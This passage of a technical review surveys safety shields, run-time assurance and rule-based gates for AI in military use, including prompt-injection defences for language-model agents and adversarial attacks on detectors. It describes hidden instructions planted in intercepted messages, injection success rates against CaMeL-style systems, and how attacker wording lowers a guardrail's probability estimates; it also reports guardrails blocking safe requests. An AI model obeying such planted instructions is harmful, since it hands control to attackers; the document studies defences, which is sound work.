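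In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate how often the perception network confuses each state with another. Because their data are limited, they give each error rate a range, such as 10 to 30 per cent. The shield tracks the range of probabilities that the agent could reasonably assign to each state. In their worked example, the agent begins with a probability of 40 to 60 per cent that it is in state 1, and a new observation moves this to between 54 and 87 per cent. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower figure, 54 per cent, so it allows the action if the designer requires 50 per cent confidence and blocks it if the designer requires 60 per cent.

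The next table compares this shield with a simpler one that uses a single estimate of each error rate. It gives the percentage of 200 simulated runs that ended in failure or with the agent stuck, at the setting that produced the fewest failures. The "worst-case" columns use error rates from a search of the estimated ranges for those that cause the most failures.

| Shield | Taxiing, sampled error rates | Taxiing, worst-case rates | Obstacle course, sampled error rates | Obstacle course, worst-case rates |
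|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 35.5 failed, 15.5 stuck | 37.5 failed, 14 stuck | 16 failed, 52 stuck | 12 failed, 56 stuck |
| Ranges | 25.5 failed, 21.5 stuck | 27 failed, 34.5 stuck | 6 failed, 80 stuck | 8 failed, 78 stuck |

The shield with ranges always had fewer failures, partly because it stopped more runs. On the obstacle course it completed only 14 per cent of runs safely, compared with 32 per cent for the single-estimate shield. An aircraft that gets stuck on a taxiway can wait for help, but one in the air may have no safe way to wait. Carr and colleagues' method did worse in the taxiing task. It blocked almost every run from the first step because the perception errors left no set of possible states from which it could guarantee safety.

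The formal guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. If the shield requires a confidence β at each step and the model's movements are otherwise safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for H steps is β to the power H. At the strictest setting tested, 0.95, this is only 36 per cent over the 20 steps of the taxiing task. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. Even the worst-case tests stayed within those ranges, but an attacker who can make a camera misread the scene at will could push the error rate to nearly 100 per cent.

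### When the model is uncertain

Two papers from June 2026 deal with uncertainty about what will happen next. Both still assume that the shield reads the current state correctly.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an environment whose probabilities are unknown. They sample each action many times in a simulator and estimate a range for each probability, with 95 per cent confidence that all the ranges are correct. The shield assumes the worst values within those ranges. It gives the agent a budget for the probability of breaking the rule and allows only choices whose worst-case expected risk stays within the remaining budget.

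The robust shields met the required safety level at every sample size for which one could be built, in two versions each of three simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game. A standard shield that used the best single estimate of each probability often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when samples were few. With few samples, the robust shields were overcautious, and in one Pac-Man version the probability ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments could easily have missed rare failures and are weaker evidence than the mathematical proof.

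Sampling alone also cannot prove that an event never happens. To rule one out, the researchers must either know beforehand which events are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible event. Neither is easy in war, because an enemy may hold back a tactic until it matters.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a method that can replace the probabilities with an opponent who always makes the worst move for the system. In the paper's demonstration, an agent had to cross a small grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoid capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. The shield covers any movement that the opponent's part of the model allows, but not tampering with the agent's view of the grid.

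Their software also includes a practical answer to getting stuck. If no action meets the designer's risk limit, the shield allows the least risky ones. The system can then always act, but in the most dangerous states the limit no longer applies. A limit on each step can be misleading even when it does apply, because risks accumulate. For an agent that sees the true state, Scarbro and colleagues proved that if the shield limits risk to λ at each step and never runs out of actions, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

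1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.01 and n = 100, this upper limit is 63 per cent. The actual risk may be much lower, but a commander who is told "1 per cent" should ask whether that is per step or per mission.

Another obstacle is that Pranger and Könighofer's software has to list every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models. To shield something like the StarCraft planner, engineers would need a much simpler model that kept only the facts relevant to safety.

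### A safety policy that was itself learned

In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested deliberate attacks on 20 learned controllers for simulated machines, including walking robots, a helicopter and an F-16. Their attack searched for small changes to a machine's state, such as its position or speed, that would make the controller lose control. These changes represented physical disturbances, like a bump in the ground or mild turbulence, rather than false sensor readings. The search found weaknesses much more often than random changes did. For the F-16, it caused a failure in 2.6 per cent of trials, compared with 0.01 per cent for random changes.

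Xiong and colleagues' defence, which they call a shield, consists of a detector and an auxiliary policy that takes over from the original controller when the detector classifies a state as dangerous. They trained both parts. The detector learned from examples the attack had found, and the auxiliary policy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching states the detector classified as safe. Written rules, such as a minimum height for a walking robot's body, defined failure and contributed to the rewards. At run time, the only fixed rule was to switch policies when the detector classified a state as dangerous, so the defence was mostly a learned filter.

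Xiong and colleagues measured its success in two ways, and the results differ sharply for some machines:

| Controller | Attacks on the original controller that the defence stopped | Reduction in unsafe states when the attack targeted the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.93% |
| Hopping robot (one of three) | 97.8% | 27.97% |
| F-16 | 96.4% | 96.69% |
| Helicopter | 100% | 100% |

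The last column is closer to an adaptive attack, because the search could look for weaknesses in the combined system. The humanoid had the smallest reduction of the 20 controllers, at 22.93 per cent. Its defence stopped nine in ten of the old attacks but removed less than a quarter of the unsafe states that a new search could find. The helicopter's perfect score means only that this search found no failures.

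Xiong and colleagues state that their method gives no verifiable guarantee. A system cannot recover from some states, such as when a robot is already falling. The detector may also miss attacks unlike those in its training data, and the auxiliary policy may choose badly even when the detector is right. A shield computed from a game avoids the last two problems, but only where engineers can write down an adequate model. Xiong and colleagues designed their method for machines whose dynamics are unknown, which is the main argument for learning the defence.

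### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers can also use a controller they cannot verify by pairing it with one they can. This design is called the Simplex architecture and is a form of run-time assurance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simpler baseline controller when continuing might make an accident unavoidable. In the drone example, a neural network could fly the route, and the baseline controller would only brake to a hover. The decision module would switch before the drone left the winning region.

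The timing of the switch matters most. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. The decision module must therefore check whether the baseline controller can still stop the machine in time from its current state. Because this check does not depend on how the advanced controller works, engineers can retrain the neural network without verifying the safety mechanism again, which would be useful for a military system that needs frequent updates.

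Later designs relax parts of the original. In the traditional version, the baseline controller keeps control for good once it has taken over, so one false alarm could end a mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural network and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe command. Retraining in the field would need care in war, since an enemy who falsified the sensor data would also influence what the network learns. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller in advance by checking safety during operation. In its simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

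These guarantees cover the machine's movement, but the decision module still needs to know where the machine is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, addresses part of this problem by proposing a monitor that also checks whether the system's assumptions still hold and whether the system is nearing conditions in which it failed during testing. Such a monitor could catch an attack that produced implausible readings, but plausible false readings would be harder to detect.

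### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known action gate designed for weapons is the ethical governor. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) built and demonstrated a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. It was meant to keep an autonomous system's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Robohub that much of the work was based on first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties.

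The governor's central operation is simple. Let ρ be the lethal response that the system proposes in a given situation, and let P be the set of lethal responses that the rules permit there. Then

governor(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in P, and the null response otherwise

The null response means the system does not carry out the lethal action. The governor can withhold an attack but cannot start one. When it intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator about the constraints the proposal may have broken.

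Arkin and colleagues designed the governor to enforce legal limits, not to resist deception. It checks a response against the rules for the situation the system has perceived. If an enemy makes the system mistake a hospital for a missile launcher, the governor will not apply a rule against firing on hospitals and may approve the strike.

It is unclear whether any armed force intended to use the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers finish such a project, hand it in and "get little or no feedback", although the Department of Defense had kept talking to him.

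## Rule checks on language models that advise or act

An image classifier's label or a planner's move comes from a fixed list, so engineers can write rules that name each possible output. A language model can write any sentence, so the system must translate its output into a structured claim with a target, a place and a time before the gate can apply a rule such as "no strikes within 500 metres of a hospital". This translation can introduce errors even when nobody is attacking the system.

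### From sentences to structured claims

Suppose a model advises: "Unless the lead vehicle turns back at the bridge, engage it before it reaches the town." A parser, the program that extracts the fields, might produce:

engage(target = lead vehicle, place = bridge, condition = none)

The parser has dropped the condition and put the attack in the wrong place. The gate therefore checks a claim that is not in the model's output, and may pass an order to attack a vehicle that has turned back.

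Tool calls avoid part of this problem. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that software can carry out, such as move_drone(D4, grid 31). The model fills in the fields, so no parser has to interpret prose. But the fields may still differ from what the user wanted, and the gate can check only what they contain.

Some requirements are hard to translate into program code. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for customer-service, in-car and medical-records assistants, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Many of the others depended on judgement. One barred an airline assistant from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A developer could test for the exact word "compensation", but that would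 miss a customer who asked for money back.

The law of war also has requirements of this kind. Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no program can determine whether it is from the fields of a tool call. A gate could instead apply a narrower rule, such as referring every strike expected to cause any civilian casualties to a legal adviser.

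### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or may hide the instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as an intercepted message or a web page (indirect injection). The model receives an officer's request and the intercepted message as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the message as an instruction.

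An enemy can attempt this without access to the network's weights or computers, because anyone who expects a message to be intercepted can choose its words. Ordinary disinformation, such as a false report that a bridge is intact, misleads the model about the world, whereas an injection, such as a hidden instruction to cancel a reconnaissance flight, is meant to control the model's choice of action. Rules can do much more against injections than against disinformation.

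### A gate on tool calls

Suppose an officer asks a model to review the night's reports and send a surveillance drone wherever it is most needed. The model proposes to send drone D4 to grid 31 at 06:00. The gate extracts the fields and makes four checks:

| Check | Rule | Where the gate gets its facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The officer must control D4 | Login record and unit list | Pass |
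| Area | Grid 31 must lie in the unit's assigned zone | Stored map | Pass |
| Time | The unit's orders must be in force at 06:00 | Order database and clock | Pass |
| Origin | A person or trusted record must have supplied the grid | Log of each value's source | Fail: intercepted message |

If all four checks passed, the system would send the drone. If the officer did not control D4, it would refuse. Here it refers the request to the officer, who can read the message and decide. The gate takes none of its facts from the model's account, so including "the commander has approved this" in the message has no effect.

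Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate of this kind for customer-service and office assistants. Its decision rule is:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails to run)

Under the last condition, missing data blocks the call. The rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the model to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies the written policy correctly. The proof assumes that the gate's facts are true and that every consequential call passes through the gate, so it does not cover an enemy who tampers with the stored records.

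In a customer-service benchmark with no attacker, five models made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed something without the gate, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the gate only refused the call, and to 70.9 per cent when it also reported which rule the call had broken.

A second benchmark used prompt injection and measured the attack success rate, which in this and the other injection studies means the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieved their goal. The rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent for direct attacks and from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent for indirect ones. But the models had permission only to read data, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Much of the protection probably came from forbidding nearly every action that an attacker or a user might want.

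Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a permitted call close to a blocked one. It found a provably acceptable change for 88 of 252 calls that the gate had blocked because of a wrong value. Such a change may be sensible when it reduces a payment to fit a budget, but not when it moves a strike to the nearest permitted coordinates.

A gate must also ensure that the action it approves is the one carried out. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses a secret key to compute a code from every field of a proposed action. A separate program, the only one able to carry out actions, recomputes the code just before acting. If anyone has changed the recipient of an email since its approval, the codes differ and the program does not send it. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, this system cut the attack success rate from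 31.5 to 0.6 per cent, but success on tasks without an attack also fell, from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted.

### Tracking where data came from

The origin check in the drone example needs a record of where each value came from. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds the whole system around such a record. It divides the work between two language models:

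- The privileged model sees the user's request but no outside material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
- The quarantined model reads the outside material and extracts values from it, such as a grid reference. It cannot call any tools.

An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs the plan. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and checks the labels against written policies before each tool call. Labels carry over to anything calculated from a value. In the version that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*, a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input:

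trust(f(a, b)) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

A route calculated from the officer's own position and a destination in an intercepted message therefore counts as untrusted. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects this idea to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s.

Suppose the officer asks the system to read a message and send a drone to the grid reference in it. An instruction hidden in the message to switch off a jammer cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan before the quarantined model opened the message. But a false grid reference in the message can still send the drone to the wrong place. A policy that rejects untrusted grid references can stop this, but it will also reject true ones. This conflict causes much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness.

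Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an original result of 67 per cent of AgentDojo tasks completed under the strict policy. Later tests have generally found lower figures. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, their own system. Randori also tracks the origin of data, but its planner may "endorse" an untrusted value, which means marking it as acceptable before seeing it. These are the results with one language model, MiMo-v2.5:

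| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, endorsement not allowed | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. Even so, the table suggests that fixing the plan in advance stops most of the attacks in this benchmark. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the plan. Turning on the policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

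With another model, GPT-5.2, two attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the system to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking cannot distinguish a true instruction from a false one if the user has told the system to follow the document's instructions. An officer who asks a model to "carry out the tasking in this message" creates the same problem.

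Other evaluations also found that CaMeL protects well against attacks but often fails the user's task. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks on a benchmark of seven assistants but scored only 31.0 per cent for usefulness. It completed no tasks for three of the assistants, because its planner could not work out the whole flow of data in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stopped the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the system made at most two tool calls, so some attacks may have failed only because the system did so little.

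Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tested CaMeL with no attacks at all. It completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Their extension, CaMeLoT, completed 51, and both systems blocked the same 17 harmless plans. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, using a model checker, a program that examines every path the plan could take. It can therefore apply rules about order and about things that must eventually happen, such as:

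AG(isolate_host → approval_requested)

AF(isolate_host)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "at some point on every path". The first rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network before the system has asked for human approval. The second requires the plan to disconnect the computer eventually. In a simulated cyber-defence centre, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The gap is expected because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL could not express, but the second rule shows how a gate can detect an attack that makes a system do nothing.

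A language model can also help CaMeLoT turn a user's request into rules. The model may choose only from fixed forms such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code rejects any rule that mentions an unknown tool. This prevents badly formed rules, but a well-formed rule can still misstate the request.

Dividing the work among several agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL. One agent correctly treated a database entry as untrusted, but the entry's contents later reached a second agent as part of an instruction, which the second agent trusted. The researchers proved that, under fairly general conditions, protecting each agent separately does not protect the team. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

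On a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of CaMeL and zero with the remedy. These tests used no policy checks. Without a defence, two older models accounted for most of the successful attacks, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of professional tasks, separate copies of CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. More capable models may therefore lose less task success under this kind of defence.

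*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed benchmarks such as AgentDojo often greatly overstate how well defences protect against adaptive attacks, although some defences that limit tool calls held up better than text filters.

### Guardrails that combine learned detectors with logic

CaMeL's policies depend on where a value came from, not on what it means. Other systems are designed to assess meaning, using neural networks to estimate facts about a text and logical rules to draw a conclusion from them. *R²-Guard* (2024) puts hand-written safety rules into a probabilistic graphical model, the same general approach KEMLP uses for road signs. *ShieldAgent* (2025) organises rules into circuits for different kinds of action, then plans a series of checks, using software tools and other operations, to determine whether each fact in a rule is true. Hong and colleagues class it as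 a neural guardrail because it relies on language models to find the relevant rules and carry out the checks.

In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model answers "True" or "False" to questions about a request and the reply to it. The system turns the scores for the two answers into a probability:

P(fact) = score(True) / [score(True) + score(False)]

A logic program then combines these probabilities. Suppose a rule classes an exchange as unsafe if the request is for help with a crime and the reply provides that help. If the two conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule gives a probability of 0.72 that the exchange is unsafe. If an attacker's wording lowers the first probability to 0.1, the result falls to 0.08, which is below a blocking threshold of 0.5, so the exchange is allowed. The program applies the rule correctly both times, but its inputs come from a network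 that processes the attacker's text.

On XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests, PL-Guard reduced the share of unsafe requests that the model complied with from 22.0 to 0.5 per cent. A language model acting as judge reduced it to 6.0 per cent. But PL-Guard also blocked 14.4 per cent of safe requests, compared with 5.2 per cent for the judge. XSTest does not test hidden instructions in documents.

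That omission matters because surrounding text can affect learned detectors even when nobody intends it to. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to a learned guardrail's input could change its verdict. Letting one model reason for longer reduced these changes only slightly. A military assistant that reads many reports would give its detectors this kind of mixed input.

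### Checking advice to a commander

A gate on tool calls offers little protection when the model only gives advice, and the advice itself needs some check. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect the final text it shows the user, so a summary could repeat a hidden instruction that the user then follows.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the radar study *ARMOR*, tests whether language models know the rules that their advice should follow. It has 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, based on US documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Three language models drafted the questions from extracts, and people checked them. One question is what limits an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and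 that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

Johns and colleagues tested 21 models. The average scores they list range from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning than on clearly structured rules, such as those on when troops may fire. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, and some refusals seemed to come from safety filters reacting to words such as "engage". Most of the models were small or fairly old, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

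The benchmark does not test models against deliberate attack, and Johns and colleagues state that it does not capture "adversarial deception". Every question presents its facts as true, so a model with a perfect score could still apply the right rule to a target that an enemy had disguised, as Arkin's ethical governor could. Johns and colleagues suggest adding a separate compliance checker, which could refer doubtful cases to a person. They also suggest using the benchmark to train small models as checkers, but these would be learned filters, not symbolic gates.

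*Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts* (Nias, Baddol and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Howard University that puts a layer of rules between a language model and the officer who reads its answer. A parser picks out objects, their status or affiliation, places, times and conditional wording. Rules then match these details to standard military map symbols. Under "uncertainty gating", the system withholds a symbol if the details are incomplete or the inference is not reliable enough. The officer can then take a missing symbol as a sign that the answer is ambiguous.

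The system always shows the model's full answer, even when it withholds symbols, so it does not gate the advice. Nias and colleagues present an architecture and a pilot interface but have not tested the design with military users or under attack. Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of deception. A vague but honest report might produce no symbol, while a forged report with a clear location, affiliation and time could pass every check and put a false enemy unit on the map.

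## Attacks that make the rules read false facts

Gating fails if an attacker also controls the facts that the rules read. An enemy who wants a gate to accept a lorry as a tank can make a detector report a turret that is not there by altering the sensor data, tampering with the detector's training data or putting something turret-shaped on the lorry. If a rule reads stored records instead, an enemy can try to plant a false entry.

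### Symbol grounding as a target

A neural network usually does the symbol grounding, turning sensor data into facts, so a turret detector is open to FGSM and PGD in the same way as the classifier it is supposed to check. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that robustness depends on the network that recognises the attributes. Their bound on how far an attack can move the final answer has this form:

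change in the label's probabilities ≤ Σₖ (change in the probabilities of attribute k)

Each term is the most that an attack within the budget can shift those probabilities, averaged over the inputs. If an attack can shift the probabilities for tracks, turret and gun by at most 0.05 each, it can shift the probability of "tank" by at most 0.15. All the terms on the right describe the detectors, not the probabilistic model that infers the label from them. The bound assumes that the attributes are independent of one another given the image.

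An attack on one detector can affect others even when each has its own network. Chen and Zhao used a separate small network for each road-sign attribute, such as colour or shape, and attacked one attribute at a time. The accuracy of the other detectors also fell sharply. They attribute this to the data, in which diamond-shaped signs were always white, so a network could learn to recognise "white" partly from the diamond shape. An attack on the shape then also changed the reported colour. Similarly, if every vehicle with a turret in a training set also has tracks, the turret detector may respond to the tracks.

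Detectors that share one network are even more likely to fail together. Separating the networks only partly solves this, because they must also learn to use different features. Chen and Zhao encouraged this with adversarial training that attacked a randomly chosen attribute in each example. After this training, an attack on one attribute did much less damage to the others.

### What the Scallop experiments found

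In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a program of known rules makes a system harder to attack. The lead author and most of the team worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They built pairs of systems around the same type of neural network. In one system the network produced the answer itself, and in the other it supplied facts to a program written in Scallop, a logic programming language that calculates with probabilities.

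Suppose two images each show a digit from 0 to 2, and the program must add them. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6. A total of 3 can come from 1 + 2, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or from 2 + 1, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so its probability is 0.46. The number of combinations grows quickly with more images, so Scallop keeps only the k most probable ones for each answer. With k = 1, it would give the total of 3 a probability of 0.42. Gradients can pass through these calculations, so developers can train the network using the program's final answer, and an attacker can use the gradients to target that answer.

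The attacker had white-box access to both the network and the program. The attack success rate is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removed, and the ranges cover versions with different values of k:

| Task | Clean accuracy, network alone | Clean accuracy, with program | Attack success, network alone | Attack success, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s in five digit images | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
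| Adding three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Ten kinds of object in small photographs | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaves of 11 classes | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Thirteen spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder, tracing a line between dots | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

The budget was 0.03 for the digits, the photographs and Pathfinder, close to the 8/255 used in many other studies. On leaves, attacks of that size always succeeded, so the researchers cut the budget to 0.007. The budget for speech was 0.001.

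The program helped most with arithmetic. In the counting task, the network without a program had to learn to count as well as to recognise digits, and an attacker could exploit weaknesses in either skill. The Scallop program counts without error, so an attack can change its answer only by making the network misread a 3 or 4 as some other digit, or some other digit as a 3 or 4. Misreading a 7 as a 9, or a 3 as a 4, leaves the count unchanged.

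The results for different numbers of images fit this explanation. With two images, attacks removed 5.4 per cent of accuracy without the program and about 3.4 per cent with it. If misread digits were the only weakness, and each image failed independently, the losses with five images would be roughly:

- without the program, 1 − (1 − 0.054)^(5/2), or 13 per cent
- with the program, 1 − (1 − 0.034)^(5/2), or 8 per cent.

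The loss with the program was 7 to 9 per cent, as predicted. Without it, the loss was 31 per cent, more than twice the prediction, probably because of the learned counting.

Richards and colleagues report an even larger gap for adding five digits, where the attack success rate was 99 per cent without the program and 10 to 11 per cent with it. That comparison is less informative because the network alone was right only 28.3 per cent of the time on clean images. They also used only one attack budget per task, so the results do not show how quickly the advantage would disappear under stronger attacks.

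For leaves and speech, the program made attacks more successful. It identified a leaf from its shape, edge and texture, and a word from up to six phonemes, the sounds that make up speech. These rules look up an answer and do not take over a difficult calculation from the network. They may also give the attacker more targets, since any one false fact can change the answer. If an attack has an independent 30 per cent chance of falsifying each of three facts, it has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance of falsifying at least one. All three leaf features came from a single network with three outputs, whereas earlier work had used a separate network for each. The researchers did not test whether separate networks would have resisted attacks better.

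In that example, one false fact may only cause a gate to block, since a bypass needs all three facts to support the false label. As calculated earlier, the chance of that is 2.7 per cent if the facts really are independent. The study's figures therefore measure how fragile the grounding is, not how often a gate would fail.

Training data are usually scarce in military work, and whether a program helps in that case also depends on the task. With 5 per cent of the training data, the system that added three digits with a program was 91.7 per cent accurate and lost 11.5 per cent of that accuracy under attack. The network alone was 17.8 per cent accurate. On the photographs, the network alone was more accurate, at 41.1 per cent compared with 30.1 per cent with the program.

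### Enough facts to notice a forgery

The program for the photographs used 11 facts, such as "has wheels" and "is a mammal". Richards and colleagues chose the smallest set that would distinguish the ten classes, so some classes differ in only one fact. A cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, which are rarely visible in a photograph. An attacker who forges that fact makes the program classify one animal as the other.

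Chen and Zhao show how extra facts can help. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. The number of false attributes that the system can correct is then

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If d = 1, as with the cat and the dog, the system can correct nothing. If d = 3, one false attribute still leaves the description closer to the right class than to any other. Error-correcting codes use the same formula to repair damaged messages. A gate that only has to notice a forgery can do better, because it takes at least d false attributes to turn one class's description into another's. With d = 3, two false attributes would still produce a mismatch.

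The improved system, RNPC, counts near matches as well as exact matches as evidence for a class. A sign that appears to be blue, round and slashed matches no known sign, but it is one attribute away from the red no-entry sign, so it counts towards "no entry". On images of five digits, with d = 5 and an attack on one digit at a budget of 0.11, RNPC stayed more than 80 per cent accurate, while the original system fell below 40 per cent. Both used the same trained detectors and probabilistic model. The way a system combines its facts can therefore greatly affect its accuracy under attack, even though the general bound depends only on the detectors.

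The advantage tended to shrink when the attack targeted more than r attributes. On the road signs, r was 1, but attacks on one attribute spread to others, and RNPC did no better than the original system. Chen and Zhao also restricted their datasets to classes that differed in at least three attributes. A tank and a self-propelled howitzer both have tracks, a turret and a gun, so a defender would need to find other attributes that distinguish the two vehicles and train reliable detectors for those attributes.

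### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut caused the program's worst result, which was on Pathfinder. The task is to decide whether a line connects two dots in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The network supplied 1,024 facts about which pixels contained dots and 1,984 about which neighbouring pixels were connected, and the program then looked for a path. The network had no labels for these facts and learned only from whether the final answer was right.

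Richards and colleagues plotted the facts and found that they did not match the dots and lines in the pictures. The network had learned to report the same imaginary circuit for every image and to set the answer by switching a single dot on or off. Its accuracy on clean images was about the same as that of the network without a program, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Under attack, it lost nearly all of that accuracy. An attacker only had to flip one meaningless symbol, which the rules about paths did nothing to prevent.

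Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how such shortcuts arise. In their main example, a self-driving car learns with this rule:

pedestrian ∨ red_light → stop

If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers later add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present. The car may then drive on with a pedestrian ahead, because the network has reported only a red light. Formal verification would not catch this, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true does not show that the network reports pedestrians correctly.

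Shortcuts are possible when different sets of facts lead to the same answer. Suppose the network reports two facts, c₁ and c₂, each either 0 or 1. If the program returns 2c₁ + c₂, the four combinations give four different answers, so a network that always gets the answer right must have the facts right. If the program returns c₁ ∨ c₂, three of the four combinations give the answer 1, and the network can confuse them and still get the answer right. Most military rules are closer to the second program, because many situations lead to the same order to hold fire.

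A network can also satisfy a rule by avoiding its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model trained to satisfy "if P, then Q" may learn never to report P. A network trained mainly on the rule "every tank has a turret" could satisfy it by never reporting a tank.

The most direct remedy is to supervise the intermediate symbols by giving the network labelled examples of turrets and tracks as well as of tanks. A few examples can be enough in simple tasks. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used one labelled example of each concept as a prototype, and the network classified new inputs by their similarity to it. This raised the average F1 score for the concepts from 4 to 96 per cent in a digit task and from 25 to 94 per cent in a task with simple geometric patterns. (F1 combines the share of detections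 that are correct with the share of real instances that the detector finds.) These scores measure whether the symbols have the right meanings, so they do not show how well the symbols withstand an attack.

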